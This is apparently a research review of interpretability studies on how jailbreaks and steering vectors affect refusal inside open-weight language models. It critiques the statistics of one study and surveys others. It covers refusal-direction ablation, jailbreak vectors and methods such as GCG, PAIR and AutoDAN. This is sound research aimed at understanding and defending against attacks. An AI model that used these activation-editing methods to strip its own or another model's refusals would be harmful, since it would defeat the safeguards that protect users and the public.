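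It is less clear which prompts it affected. One or two of the nine may well be false positives. Under a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, a prompt would need a p-value below 0.0005, and only a result of five out of five against zero out of ten meets that threshold. Chia and Pan don't report the counts for individual prompts, so readers can't tell whether any prompt met it.

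The test could also have missed many real effects. If the push raised a prompt's success rate from 20 to 80 per cent, the prompt would pass the test about 62 per cent of the time. If the rise were from 30 to 70 per cent, which is still large, it would pass only 29 per cent of the time. So the push may have changed the responses to many more than nine of the 99 prompts. We know that the effect isn't zero, but we know very little about how big it is. Pooling the 495 pushed responses and 990 control responses would have been more informative. Comparing the rates within each prompt and averaging the differences would give the size of the effect, with an uncertainty interval.

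The jailbreak count also depends on which responses GPT-4o judged to be jailbroken. A push can damage a model's text, and Chia and Pan don't report whether the pushed responses remained coherent, or whether the model could still answer harmless questions. GPT-4o's verdicts varied a lot on ambiguous responses, so a push that made such responses more common could have raised the count without making the model much more willing to help.

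### Comparison with a random vector

To test whether any push of this size would have had the same effect, Chia and Pan shuffled the 4,096 entries of their vector. The shuffled vector has the same length but points in a different direction, usually almost at right angles to the original. They applied it to the nine prompts that had passed and compared five responses with the push to five without it. None of the nine prompts showed a significant increase in jailbroken responses.

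The table shows that this test is stricter than the one for the targeted vector. The targeted vector would have passed with four jailbroken responses out of five against one out of ten (p = 0.017), but the shuffled vector would have failed with four out of five against one out of five (p = 0.103).

How much this matters depends on how large an effect one wants to rule out. If the shuffled vector raised the success rate of all nine prompts from 20 to 80 per cent, the chance of missing the rise in every one of them would be about 1.4 per cent. For a rise from 30 to 70 per cent, it would be about 23 per cent. The control therefore makes it unlikely that a shuffled vector is a powerful jailbreak, but it does not rule out a moderate effect.

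The selection also favours the targeted vector, because the nine prompts were chosen for their successful pushed runs, and part of that success was probably luck. For a fair comparison, the shuffled vector would need its own pilot on all the safe prompts, followed by the same test with ten control runs. The case for the targeted vector would be strong if only two or three prompts passed that test, but there would be no case if nine did.

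Chia and Pan want to show that the targeted vector does more than the randomly shuffled one, but they never compare the two directly. Two effects can be similar in size even when one is statistically significant and the other is not. For example, three jailbroken responses out of five with the targeted vector and one out of five with the shuffled vector would fit everything they report about a prompt, but the difference between these counts has a p-value of 0.26.

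Shuffling may not be the right control, because a shuffled vector points mostly along directions in which real activations hardly vary. A vector between two arbitrary groups of prompts, such as prompts about malware and prompts about passwords, could affect the model more than a shuffled one even though it has no connection with safety. A better control would assign the labels "safe" and "jailbroken" at random, repeat the whole procedure and push the model with the resulting vector. This would show how a vector made from these prompts affects the model when it contains no information about their outcomes.

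### The push in later layers

Chia and Pan then followed the push from layer 9 to the end of the network, again with the nine prompts. At each later layer they used t-SNE to plot pushed and unpushed activations together and measured how well the plot's first dimension separated them:

score = 2 × |AUC − 0.5|

AUC is another name for AUROC. The score is 0 when the two groups are mixed and 1 when they are completely separate. They did the same for the shuffled vector. The targeted push distinctly separated the groups, and the separation continued through the later layers, while the shuffled one produced little separation.

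The measurement is unreliable. Because of the limits of t-SNE, the score can't show whether the shift grew or shrank from layer to layer. The score also uses an absolute value, so its average would be above 0 even if the groups didn't differ. With nine activations per group, that average would be about 0.22.

Nine prompts, each run with and without the push, give 18 different last-token activations per layer, but the t-SNE setting (a perplexity of 30) needs about 30 neighbours for each. Chia and Pan must have included more activations, perhaps from repeated runs, but they don't report what these were. Repeating a prompt with the same push would add only identical copies, which form tight clumps in a plot without adding information.

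Even a perfect measurement would have found a lasting difference, because of how the prompts were chosen. The nine prompts had passed the behavioural test, so the push had presumably changed the response to most of them. A push at layer 9 can only change a response by changing activations in the layers above it, so finding a difference there is not a separate discovery. Comparing the nine with the 90 prompts that failed the test would have been more informative. If the shift persisted in the nine but faded in the 90, persistence would be linked to jailbreaking. If it persisted in all 99, it would not explain why only some responses changed.

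The contrast with the shuffled vector has a possible explanation that doesn't involve attractors. Chia and Pan name their activations after Llama's normalisation steps. After attention, Llama makes a normalised copy of the residual vector for the feed-forward block, while the residual stream continues past the block. If they added the push to this copy, it affected later layers only through the feed-forward block's output. The block may well respond more strongly to a direction in which real prompts differ than to a shuffled one. The shuffled push would then have largely disappeared at the first step, while the residual stream would have carried the block's response to the targeted push into later layers.

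Chia and Pan also compared pushed activations only with unpushed ones, not with those from prompts that jailbroke the model without a push. The push could therefore have moved the activations somewhere that no ordinary prompt leads to. If there is a jailbreak state, the pushed activations should become more similar to those of unaided jailbreaks in the layers after the push, including in directions that the push itself didn't change.

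The barrier is also untested. It would appear as a threshold as α gradually increases, but Chia and Pan report no results for different strengths. They also don't report subtracting the vector from the activations of successful jailbreaks. That experiment would have been the most relevant to their purpose, because a defence has to turn jailbroken responses into safe ones. Subtracting the vector might not restore refusals, even if adding it makes them less likely.

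### One model and one kind of request

Chia and Pan note that all their questions concerned cybersecurity, so the direction they found may be specific to that subject. They call the effect modest and propose repeated or consensus judgements to reduce the noise in GPT-4o's labels. They used only one model. They expect the method to work on other models of the same general design, and suggest that the effect may be stronger in smaller ones because these have less capacity to represent information, but they tested neither idea.

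The study does not seem to have been independently replicated yet. Promptfoo, which maintains a catalogue of attacks on language models, lists it as a preprint, gives it no severity rating and notes that the attack requires access to the model's internals. Repeating the main test would take 1,485 responses from a model that anyone can download. A replication would be more valuable if it added the missing controls, especially vectors made from randomly labelled prompts, and reported the number of jailbroken responses for every prompt.

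## What jailbreak prompts change inside a model

Chia and Pan grouped all successful jailbreaks together and looked for a single direction that leads to that group. But a role-play and a string of meaningless characters have little in common. Different types of jailbreak might all change the activations in the same way, or each type might get around refusal differently. If they differ, a vector computed from a mixed collection would average over unrelated changes, which could be one reason Chia and Pan's vector clearly affected so few prompts.

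### One vector for each type of jailbreak

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, made the main case for a shared mechanism. They combined 25 types of jailbreak with 352 harmful requests and ran them on four chat models: two sizes of Vicuna, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B. For each type that worked well enough, they computed a jailbreak vector:

v(j) = average of [h(request with jailbreak j) − h(the same request alone)]

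Here h is the activation at the end of the user's instruction. Because both prompts contain the same request, its topic largely cancels out. Like any difference in means, the vector still includes incidental features such as length. It also measures something different from Chia and Pan's vector, because it compares jailbreak prompts with bare requests instead of failed jailbreaks.

When the team applied PCA to the individual differences, prompts of the same type clustered. Even GCG prompts did, although each request had its own meaningless suffix, found by an automated search. In the Vicuna models, related types also lay close together, such as those that impose style rules and those that create an evil persona.

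The vectors for different jailbreak types all had positive cosine similarities, mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. Two random vectors with thousands of dimensions usually have a similarity close to 0. However, similarities in the observed range could arise even if the jailbreaks shared nothing except that they differ from bare requests, because the vectors all start from the same point, the average activation for bare requests. Suppose two types of jailbreak move activations to unrelated places, and these two places and the starting point are all equally far apart. The three points form an equilateral triangle, and the two jailbreak vectors are sides that meet at 60 degrees, which gives a cosine similarity of 0.5. To interpret the observed similarities, one would need the same figures for jailbreak types that usually fail, or for harmless requests in similar disguises.

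The transfer experiment is better evidence. Ball and colleagues took 20 successful examples of each jailbreak type, subtracted one type's vector while the model was running, and checked whether the model still complied. They tested every vector on every type. All the vectors had the same length, and a random vector served as a control.

In Qwen, an average of at most 0.42 per cent of attacks still succeeded with any of the jailbreak vectors applied. In the other three models, the average was below 5 per cent for most vectors and 13.85 per cent for the least effective one. With the random vector, between 57 and 71 per cent of attacks still succeeded. The vector from the meaningless suffixes stopped every attack in the three models for which the team computed one. Those attacks included role-plays and fiction that look nothing like the suffixes, so this result is hard to attribute to shared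 wording.

The random vector also stopped 29 to 43 per cent of the attacks, which suggests that many jailbreaks are fragile. But it sometimes did so by damaging the text, and some of Qwen's answers broke off after a few words. The jailbreak vectors usually produced a clear refusal, with occasional repetition.

Such transfer might occur without a shared mechanism. Subtracting v(j) removes the average activation for jailbreak j and adds the average activation for a bare harmful request, which these models normally refuse. This could restore refusal however a jailbreak had prevented it. The experiment therefore shows that the same kind of intervention can restore refusal after different jailbreaks, but those jailbreaks may still prevent refusal in different ways. It also covered only successful attacks, so it doesn't show how many harmless requests the models would refuse under the same intervention.

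Adding the vectors had the opposite effect. Between 27 and 93 per cent of harmful requests then succeeded, depending on the model and the vector, compared with 0 to 19 per cent for a random vector. Each vector seems to include a shift away from refusal, which fits earlier evidence that refusal depends largely on a single direction. The conference version, *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2026), says that diverse jailbreaks "may exploit a common internal mechanism".

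The transfer of jailbreaks between models supports the same conclusion, though less directly. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* tests 33 attacks on 20 open-weight models and finds that jailbreaks transfer more readily between models that represent harmless prompts similarly. Jailbreaks may therefore exploit something general about how models represent text, although different attacks could transfer for different reasons.

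### Do successful jailbreaks hide the harm?

Ball and colleagues also suggested that different jailbreaks might all work by weakening the model's representation of the request as harmful. To test this, they asked ChatGPT to rewrite each harmful question as a harmless one with similar wording, and took the difference between the two groups' mean activations as a harmfulness direction. They then measured how closely the activations at each token aligned with this direction.

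In the example of a harmful request with no jailbreak, the similarity rose steeply towards the end of the instruction and was still high when the refusal began. With successful jailbreaks, it was usually much lower at the end of the instruction. The reduction was greatest in the larger Vicuna model and much smaller in MPT.

The size of the reduction was a poor predictor of a jailbreak's success. Two types that hide the request among harmless writing tasks tended to produce the largest reductions, but one, which asks for poems, succeeded in only 30 to 63 per cent of attempts, depending on the model. A role-play with an "evil confidant" produced a smaller reduction in Qwen and succeeded in 97 per cent of attempts. Ball and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks may also succeed in other ways.

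These measurements also cover only successful jailbreaks. If the reduction were just as large in failed attempts of the same type, it would be a side effect of the added text and not the reason for success.

### Predicting the success of an unfamiliar attack

If all jailbreaks worked through the same change, a probe trained on some of them should also predict whether others succeed. Kirch and colleagues tested this on one model, Google's Gemma 7B, in the first version of their study, presented at a NeurIPS workshop in 2024. Only nine of their 35 attack methods succeeded more than 10 per cent of the time. The median success rate was 4 per cent, and the best method, which places five invented dialogues before the request, reached 83 per cent.

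They trained two probes on activations from the prompt. One was linear, and the other was a neural network with one hidden layer of eight units, so it could also learn curved boundaries. The tests contained equal numbers of successful and failed attempts, so chance accuracy was 50 per cent.

| Probe | Accuracy on known methods | Mean accuracy on a held-out method |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 93% | 64% |
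| Nonlinear | 87% | 59% |

Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different, nonlinear features of prompts. These accuracies don't support the claim that the features are nonlinear, because the linear probe did better in both tests. That claim depends on interventions, in which pushes guided by the nonlinear probe changed the compliance rate more than pushes along the linear one. But the team recomputed the nonlinear push for each activation and used the same linear push everywhere. A push that adjusts its size to each activation could work better even if the feature were linear.

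The later version with five models adds another argument, since nonlinear probes transferred better between layers. Kirch and colleagues also acknowledge in that version that universal features may exist that their probes cannot find.

The drop on held-out methods is the more important result, but it has at least two explanations besides different mechanisms. One is that the methods' success rates differed so much that a probe could do well by detecting which method a prompt used, as with Luo and colleagues' templates, and this would not help with a method absent from its training data.

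Second, an attack can shift all its prompts past the probe's threshold. Suppose successful attempts lie one unit further along some direction than failed ones, whatever the attack, but the text of one attack moves all its prompts five units along the same direction. A probe trained on the other attacks would then predict success for every prompt from that attack. Its accuracy would be 50 per cent, although the direction still ranks successes above failures. Measuring the AUROC within each held-out attack would show whether this happened.

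This second explanation can't account for accuracies well below 50 per cent, which would mean the probe tended to rank failures above successes. Some methods fell below chance, but their test sets contained between 62 and 202 prompts, so small shortfalls could be luck.

These results don't contradict those of Ball and colleagues. The transfer experiment shows that a push towards refusal works against many types of jailbreak, whereas the probes had to predict which attempts would succeed. Success may depend on different properties in different attacks. A fictional story might need enough detail, for instance, while a suffix might need exactly the right characters. Both could make the model stop refusing, but the activations that predict this would have little in common.

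### Following refusal through a whole response

Ball and colleagues relied mostly on activations at the end of the instruction, and Kirch and colleagues applied their probes only to the prompt. *JailbreakScope*, by He, Wang and colleagues, followed activations through entire responses. It tested seven jailbreak methods on five models from the Llama and Vicuna families and developed two measures.

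The first is the probability that a probe assigns to a prompt being safe. The probe's training data consisted of plain harmful requests and harmless rewrites of them, such as a question about protecting personal information in place of one about stealing it. It contained no jailbreaks, so a high probability for a jailbreak prompt means that the prompt's activation resembles those of harmless requests.

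The second measure concerns particular components of the model, such as attention heads, which are the parallel units that make up an attention block. For each component, He and colleagues calculated how much its output favours a typical word of refusal over a typical word of agreement:

r = o · u(refusal word) − o · u(agreement word)

where o is the component's output and each u is that word's column in the unembedding matrix. In Llama 2 7B, the two words were "Sorry" and "Sure". One attention head contributed far more to refusals than the others, and a different one stood out for agreement. The second measure is the activity of the agreement head minus that of the refusal head, up to a constant.

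The table gives the activity of these two heads in Llama 2 7B. A value of 1 is the agreement head's normal level for safe requests and the refusal head's normal level for harmful ones.

| Prompt | Disguise | Agreement head | Refusal head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe request | none | 1.00 | −0.08 |
| Harmful request | none | −0.02 | 1.00 |
| GCG | meaningless suffix | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| PAIR | rewriting by another model | 0.98 | 1.00 |
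| CodeChameleon | encryption inside a coding task | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| ReNeLLM | rewording inside another task | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| DeepInception | nested fiction | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| GPTFuzz | automatically varied templates | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| AutoDAN | role-play found by evolutionary search | 0.02 | 0.76 |

Jailbreak methods differ in how they affect the two heads, although He and colleagues summarise these results as a general pattern in which every jailbreak suppresses refusal and strengthens agreement. GCG and PAIR activate the agreement head but leave the refusal head as active as it is for a bare harmful request, while GPTFuzz mainly reduces refusal. The effect of a single method can also vary between models. ReNeLLM lowers the refusal head's activity to 0.38 in Llama 2 7B but leaves it at 1.00 in Vicuna 7B. The data fit several routes to compliance better than a single route, although the two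 heads are only a small part of each model and other components may account for some of these differences.

The probe's results also varied by jailbreak method. In Llama 2 7B, it classified ReNeLLM, CodeChameleon and DeepInception prompts as safe at every layer, but it classified AutoDAN and PAIR prompts as safe in the early layers and harmful by the last layers. The early-layer results don't mean much, because the probe only became reliable on ordinary prompts at around layer 10.

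Across individual prompts, the correlation between the two measures ranged from 0.64 to 0.79, depending on the model. He et al. take this as evidence that changes in the activations and changes in the heads go together. But some correlation is expected, because they used the probe's direction to choose the two words that define the second measure, and because the heads add their output to the same residual stream that the probe reads. The samples also seem to have been small. The p-values, if calculated in the usual way, correspond to fewer than 30 prompts per model. With 20 prompts, a correlation of 0.7 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.37 to 0.87.

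Following the whole response separated two kinds of prompt that a single reading would not distinguish. The model answered some prompts immediately. It refused others first, sometimes in a full sentence, and then answered anyway. The probe scored this second kind as less safe than immediately answered prompts with a similar shift in the two heads.

In an AutoDAN example, the refusal head was active during the first few tokens and the activations resembled those of an ordinary refusal. Later in the response this activity faded and the model began to help. In a DeepInception example, the head's activity and the activations were close to those for a safe request throughout.

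A model can therefore stop refusing without any new outside input. This is evidence against refusal being a strongly stable state during generation, but it is not decisive because the jailbreak prompt remains in the context. Responses that begin with a refusal and then comply also complicate studies that label an activation by the response that follows. A judge who reads the whole response would label it jailbroken, even though the activation at the end of the prompt would correctly indicate that the model was about to refuse.

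### Recognising harm without refusing

He and colleagues interpret their probe as measuring whether the model perceives harm. But when they converted the probe's direction into words, two of the three versions gave "Sure" and "certain" at the safe end and "Sorry" and "cannot" at the harmful end. Because these are ways to begin a response, the probe may detect that a refusal is coming, which nearly always coincides with harm for ordinary prompts.

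Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished the two by comparing activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last of the special markers that follow it. Chat software adds these markers to signal the start of the model's turn. The model can use the whole request at both positions, but refusal seems to depend heavily on the markers. Llama 3 8B refused 96 per cent of harmful requests with the markers and only 59 per cent without them.

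They then needed prompts for which harm and refusal don't coincide. These included harmful requests that the model accepted, and harmless ones that it refused because of an alarming word, such as a question about how to "strangle" financial options. For each activation h, they calculated

s = cos(h, μ₁) − cos(h, μ₂)

where μ₁ is the average activation for harmful requests that the model refused and μ₂ the average for harmless requests that it accepted. A positive s means that h is more similar to the first group.

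At the end of the instruction, requests scored correctly as harmful or harmless, whether the model went on to accept or refuse them. At the last marker the pattern reversed, and the scores followed the model's response instead. Accepted harmful requests resembled accepted harmless ones, and refused harmless requests resembled refused harmful ones. The same happened in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B, although in Llama 2 the reversal appeared only in later layers.

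Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction from these two positions. In Llama 2, the average cosine similarity between them was only about 0.1. Adding either direction could make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, the refusal rate reached 94 per cent with the harmfulness direction and 100 per cent with the refusal direction, but the harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models.

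The harmfulness and refusal directions might represent the same thing if both can cause refusals. To test this, the team devised a task in which recognising harm and saying no lead to different answers. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, and told it to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. For harmless requests, where the correct answer was "No", pushing along the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer to "Certainly", while pushing along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For harmful requests, pushing against the harmfulness direction changed "Certainly" to "No", but pushing against the refusal direction did not.

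This is good evidence that the two directions do different things, but weaker evidence that the refusal direction leaves the judgement of harm unchanged. In both cases, pushing along or against the refusal direction favoured the word that was already the correct answer, which could have hidden a change in the judgement.

Zhao and colleagues then applied their harmfulness score to successful jailbreaks. The table shows the percentage that still scored as harmful at the end of the instruction.

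| Type of jailbreak | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningless suffix | 100 | 91 | 100 |
| Jailbreak template | 100 | 100 | 54 |
| Persuasive rewording | 42 | 65 | 75 |

Most successful jailbreaks left the harmfulness score above zero. Persuasion, which rewrites the whole request with arguments for answering it, lowered the score most effectively in the two Llama models. In Qwen2, templates lowered it more often than persuasion did. This agrees with Liu and colleagues' finding about features of harmful prompts.

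It also suggests another interpretation of the reduced harmfulness that Ball and colleagues observed. Their main measurement used activations at the tag that closes the instruction, which may already reflect the coming refusal. When they computed the harmfulness direction from all tokens of the question instead, the reductions were smaller in every model except MPT. The first direction may have contained a good deal of refusal as well as harm, or the second may have been noisier.

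Safety training is meant to make a model refuse requests that it represents as harmful and accept those that it represents as harmless. Because the harm and refusal axes are partly independent, a model can also accept a request that it still represents as harmful, as with many jailbreaks, or refuse one that it represents as harmless. A persuasive jailbreak may produce low scores on both axes, as an ordinary harmless request does, while a suffix attack may lower only the refusal score. Both are successful jailbreaks, so a single "jailbroken" state would combine activations that differ in whether the model represents the request as harmful. Chia and Pan read their activations at the last position of the prompt, so their axis from safe to jailbroken probably reflects refusal more than harm.

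Describing harmfulness and refusal as two axes is still a simplification. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with the directions for other kinds of harm, compared with 0.89 for the corresponding refusal directions. The representation of harm therefore seems to vary more with the subject than the representation of refusal does. Zhao and colleagues present their study as proof that the separation exists, not as a complete account, and they tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

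### Predictions for a new jailbreak

The four accounts lead to different predictions about an attack that nobody has yet studied. On Ball and colleagues' account, a vector from an older type of jailbreak should restore refusal. This prediction has held up well, since vectors from one type stopped most attacks of the other types in all four models. However, each of these attacks was a single message. Both Ball and colleagues and He and colleagues leave open whether their findings extend to attacks that develop over several turns.

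Kirch and colleagues' account implies that a probe trained on older attacks will often fail to predict whether a new type of attack succeeds. This happened in four of their five models, but much less in Luo and colleagues' experiment, where the new types were closely related to the old ones. Probes therefore seem to fail often on attacks that differ greatly from their training examples, but this is less certain for closely related attacks.

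According to He and colleagues, a new jailbreak should make the activations look safe, weaken the refusal head and strengthen the agreement head. They trained their probe without jailbreaks, so all seven methods were new to it. But the probe still classified AutoDAN and PAIR prompts as harmful in the last layers of Llama 2 7B, and two methods left the refusal head fully active. Their account describes some jailbreaks well but does not hold for all of them.

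On Zhao and colleagues' account, a successful jailbreak should have a low refusal score, but its harmfulness score may or may not fall. The low refusal score is almost guaranteed, because the model computes its first output token from the position where they measure refusal. A successful jailbreak that starts to answer at once will therefore resemble other accepted requests there. The prediction about harmfulness is more informative, since it contradicts the idea that a jailbreak must hide the harm. In eight of the nine combinations in their table, more than half of the successful jailbreaks still scored as harmful.

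The predictions that held best all concern refusal. Models seem to refuse in much the same way across subjects, and pushing them toward refusal works against many attacks. Successful jailbreaks, by contrast, form separate clusters by type, involve different components and differ in whether they leave the model's representation of harm intact. If either side of Chia and Pan's distinction is a single state, it is more likely to be refusal. "Jailbroken" activations may have in common only that the model is about to answer.

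## When a steering vector changes behaviour

If refusal is closer to a single state than "jailbroken" is, a vector that controls refusal should be easier to find than one that leads to a jailbreak. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a vector that controls refusal in each of 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. At many places in each network, they subtracted the average activation for harmless instructions from the average for harmful ones. For each model, they kept the vector that best controlled refusal on a separate set of prompts while changing little else. This vector is called the refusal direction, r.

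### Adding the direction and taking it away

The team tested r in two ways. They first added it while the models processed harmless requests, and the models began to refuse them. When asked for three benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B declined because yoga could be dangerous. The team then gave the models 100 harmful requests and removed the component of each activation along r:

h' = h − (r̂ · h) r̂

Here r̂ is r rescaled to length 1, and r̂ · h measures how far the activation extends in the direction of r. The models had refused nearly all of these requests but now largely stopped refusing them.

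Adding the direction tests whether it is sufficient for refusal, and removing it tests whether it is necessary. Both tests are needed because a direction can pass one and fail the other. A vector that only makes the word "Sorry" more likely could produce refusals even if the model's own refusals arise differently. Removing a direction that the model needs to understand requests would end its refusals, but adding that direction to a question about yoga would not produce one. A direction that passes both tests is probably part of how the model normally refuses.

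Whether r is necessary also depends on the model and its system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. Arditi and colleagues modified some of the models to remove r permanently and tested them on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. Without a system prompt, Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9 per cent of the requests. With its default system prompt, which contains explicit safety guidelines, the figure was 22.6 per cent. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the figures were 62.9 and 4.4 per cent. The Qwen models' minimal system prompt made little difference. If most of Llama 2's other responses were refusals, it can also refuse without r. The team's further analysis suggests that the content of the system prompt explains only part of the difference.

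### Harmful, refused and jailbroken

Chia and Pan's vector points from failed jailbreaks to successful ones, so it need not be the reverse of the refusal direction r, which points from harmless requests to harmful ones. For example, suppose that one coordinate of an activation represents harm and another represents refusal, consistent with Zhao and colleagues' results. Harmless requests lie at (0, 0), and refused harmful requests lie at (1, 1). A jailbreak that prevents refusal but leaves the harm recognisable lies at (1, 0).

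In this example r is (1, 1), but the path from refused to jailbroken is (0, −1), which is 45 degrees from −r. Subtracting r from a refused request moves it to (0, 0), where the model represents the request as harmless, whereas after the jailbreak the model still represents it as harmful. The two paths coincide only for jailbreaks that also hide the harm, as some persuasive rewordings seem to do.

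*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses another contrast, between prompts that a model refused and prompts that it did not. Its labels come from the model's behaviour, as Chia and Pan's do, but its prompts are not a collection of jailbreaks. Researchers may call any of these vectors a refusal direction, but a result for one may not apply to the others.

### One direction or many

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by gradient descent, the method developers use to train neural networks. They started from a random vector and adjusted it step by step so that adding it would cause refusals, and removing it would end them without changing answers to harmless requests.

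The resulting vectors had fewer side effects than the difference in means. In Llama 3 8B, removing the difference in means lowered the TruthfulQA score from 52.8 to 48.7, while removing the new vector lowered it only to 51.0. Across seven models, the new vectors reduced this loss by about 40 per cent on average. The difference in means therefore seems to contain something besides refusal.

The team then looked for whole regions of directions that control refusal. They describe these regions as cones:

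r = λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ at least 0

The vectors b₁ to b_N are at right angles to each other, and every combination of them should pass the tests for a refusal direction. The λs can't be negative because subtracting one of the vectors would weaken refusal while the others strengthened it.

A cone might appear even in a model with only one true refusal direction. Adding any vector that points partly along that direction would strengthen refusal. Removal is a harder test, but a vector that only partly overlaps the true direction can sometimes pass it too. For example, two vectors could be at right angles to each other and each at 45 degrees to the true direction. Removing the component along either one halves the refusal signal. If the model refuses only when the signal is above 60 per cent of its usual strength, either removal stops refusal, so both vectors pass the test.

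Wollschläger and colleagues have a better argument against the idea that a single direction controls refusal. They looked for directions where removing one leaves the others unaffected, a property they call representational independence. Being at right angles doesn't guarantee this, because later layers can convert one direction into another. They found several directions that meet this stricter criterion and control refusal. They also mention concurrent work by Wenbo Pan and others, who found multiple independent refusal directions while studying how safety fine-tuning changes activations.

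In their work on refusal, Wang and colleagues define the steering dimensionality of a behaviour as the smallest number of directions that reliably causes and suppresses it, so that further directions add little. They tested subspaces of one, two, three and five directions in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. They built these subspaces by taking the differences between paired activations and applying PCA, singular value decomposition (SVD) or K-means. K-means sorts the differences into clusters and uses the average of each cluster as a direction, so with one cluster it gives the ordinary difference in means.

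For refusals of harmful requests, removing one direction worked nearly as well as removing five. In Qwen, removing three or five made the responses less coherent. K-means, SVD and PCA all worked in Qwen, but PCA failed in Llama. It may have failed there because PCA can miss the difference in means, which is the refusal direction here. These results are compatible with those of Wollschläger and colleagues, because one direction can be enough even if several different directions would each work.

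To study refusals unrelated to safety, Wang and colleagues also told the models to refuse every request and then asked harmless questions, for example about nuclear fusion. Removing the safety-related directions did little to stop these refusals, so the refusal direction represents something more specific than a general tendency to decline.

They then built separate subspaces for general refusal, but even five directions did not control it. They conclude that general refusal has a much richer geometry. However, they built the safety-refusal subspaces from activations at the end of prompts, and the general-refusal subspaces from activations at the end of complete responses, long after the model had begun to refuse. In Llama, removing the response-based directions failed even for ordinary harmful requests, where removing one prompt-based direction is known to work. At least part of the failure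 may therefore come from how the team looked for the directions.

### From the push to the refusal

How can vectors that point in different directions have the same effect? Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, traced refusal steering through Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B. They treated each model as a network of connections, each of which carries the output of one block to the input of a later one. For the same text, a connection carries different values in a pushed run and in a normal one. The team estimated how much each connection contributed to the change in the next word. They then ran the models with the most important connections at their pushed values and all the others at their normal values. The share of the effect that survived is

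faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m is the score of the word that the pushed model prefers minus the score of the word that the normal model prefers. C stands for the chosen connections, M for all of them and ∅ for none. Between 8 and 11 per cent of the connections were enough to preserve 85 per cent of the effect.

In Gemma and Llama, the team compared the difference-in-means vector with two vectors it had trained on example responses. The three vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, but their circuits, the sets of important connections, overlapped by about 90 per cent or more. The circuit for one vector preserved most of the effect of the others, while a random circuit twice the size preserved less than 10 per cent.

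This suggests that later layers respond to different steering vectors with much the same computation, which may be why so many directions can control refusal. But Cheng and colleagues tested only refusal and applied all the vectors at the same layer. A vector for politeness might use many of the same connections if these transmit the effect of any strong steering to the output. Comparing circuits for several behaviours would show how much of the overlap is specific to refusal.

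They also tested how steering affects attention. An attention head's weights determine which tokens it copies information from, but not what information it copies. When they kept the weights at their normal values, steering lost only 8.83 per cent of its effect on average. When they kept the copied information at its normal values, steering lost 64 per cent. Steering therefore works mainly by changing what information the heads copy, rather than which tokens they copy it from.

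Real jailbreaks may affect attention weights more than steering vectors do, because a jailbreak prompt adds text for the attention heads to attend to. Luo and colleagues predicted jailbreak outcomes from these weights. A steering vector that barely changes them could still produce the same response through a different mechanism.

Some steering vectors produce nonsense when researchers translate them directly into words. Cheng and colleagues got clearer results by first calculating what individual attention heads would extract from the vector. In Gemma, one head gave "prohibition" and "forbidding", and another gave "never". Other heads gave words for harm, so the vector seems to combine harm and refusal. The team picked these examples from the top 20 words for each head, so they look tidier than the full lists. One head counteracted the steering by removing the same concepts.

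The team could set 85 to 96 per cent of the vectors' entries to zero, depending on the model, and keep most of the effect. In Llama, a difference-in-means vector with only 9 of its 3,072 entries left was almost as effective as the full vector on one benchmark. Much of the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts therefore has little influence on refusal. The result doesn't show how many refusal directions exist, because a vector with most of its entries set to zero is still a single direction.

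### Vectors that fail or backfire

Contrastive vectors can also do the opposite of what researchers intend. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, computed a refusal vector from 20 pairs of contrasting examples and added it to try to make the models refuse more harmful requests. The refusal rate dropped from 78 per cent to between 36 and 44 per cent in Qwen2.5 7B, depending on the layer, and from 62 per cent to between 24 and 52 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B.

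Their vector had a cosine similarity of only 0.01 to 0.20 with the one that Arditi and colleagues' method gives, although both are differences in means and both are supposed to represent refusal. Arditi and colleagues chose theirs from many candidates because it worked, which may explain a good part of its success.

Azizi and colleagues attribute the failures to curvature. They choose a word that signals the desired behaviour and define a loss L, the negative logarithm of its probability as the next token. For a small change u to the steering vector v,

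L(v + u) ≈ L(v) + g · u + ½ uᵀ H u

where g is the slope of the loss and H, the steering Hessian, describes how quickly the slope itself changes. Along a sharp direction, the last term is large even for a small u, and along a flat direction it is close to zero. The sharpest directions had between 50 and 3,727 times as much curvature as the flattest, across 36 combinations of model, behaviour and layer. Azizi and colleagues argue that later layers amplify small changes along sharp directions into large changes in the output, and that these changes vary erratically from prompt to prompt.

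To test this, they removed the vector's component along the 15 sharpest directions. This component made up only 1 to 5 per cent of the vector's squared length, so removing it turned the vector by no more than about 13 degrees. But the refusal rate rose to between 88 and 98 per cent in Qwen and between 74 and 76 per cent in Llama. Two almost parallel vectors can therefore have opposite effects on behaviour. PCA would not have revealed the problem, because its main directions overlapped with the sharp ones no more than expected by chance.

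The team also reports that contrastive vectors had the wrong sign at most layers for three of the four behaviours. They subtracted the probability of an opposing word from that of a target word, and counted a negative result as a push in the wrong direction. As the paper defines it, the measure doesn't subtract the value without steering, so a vector with no effect would count as wrong if the model already preferred the opposing word. This may be why even random directions counted as wrong for 60 to 86 per cent of prompts in most conditions. For refusal, the target word was "I", which also begins many helpful answers.

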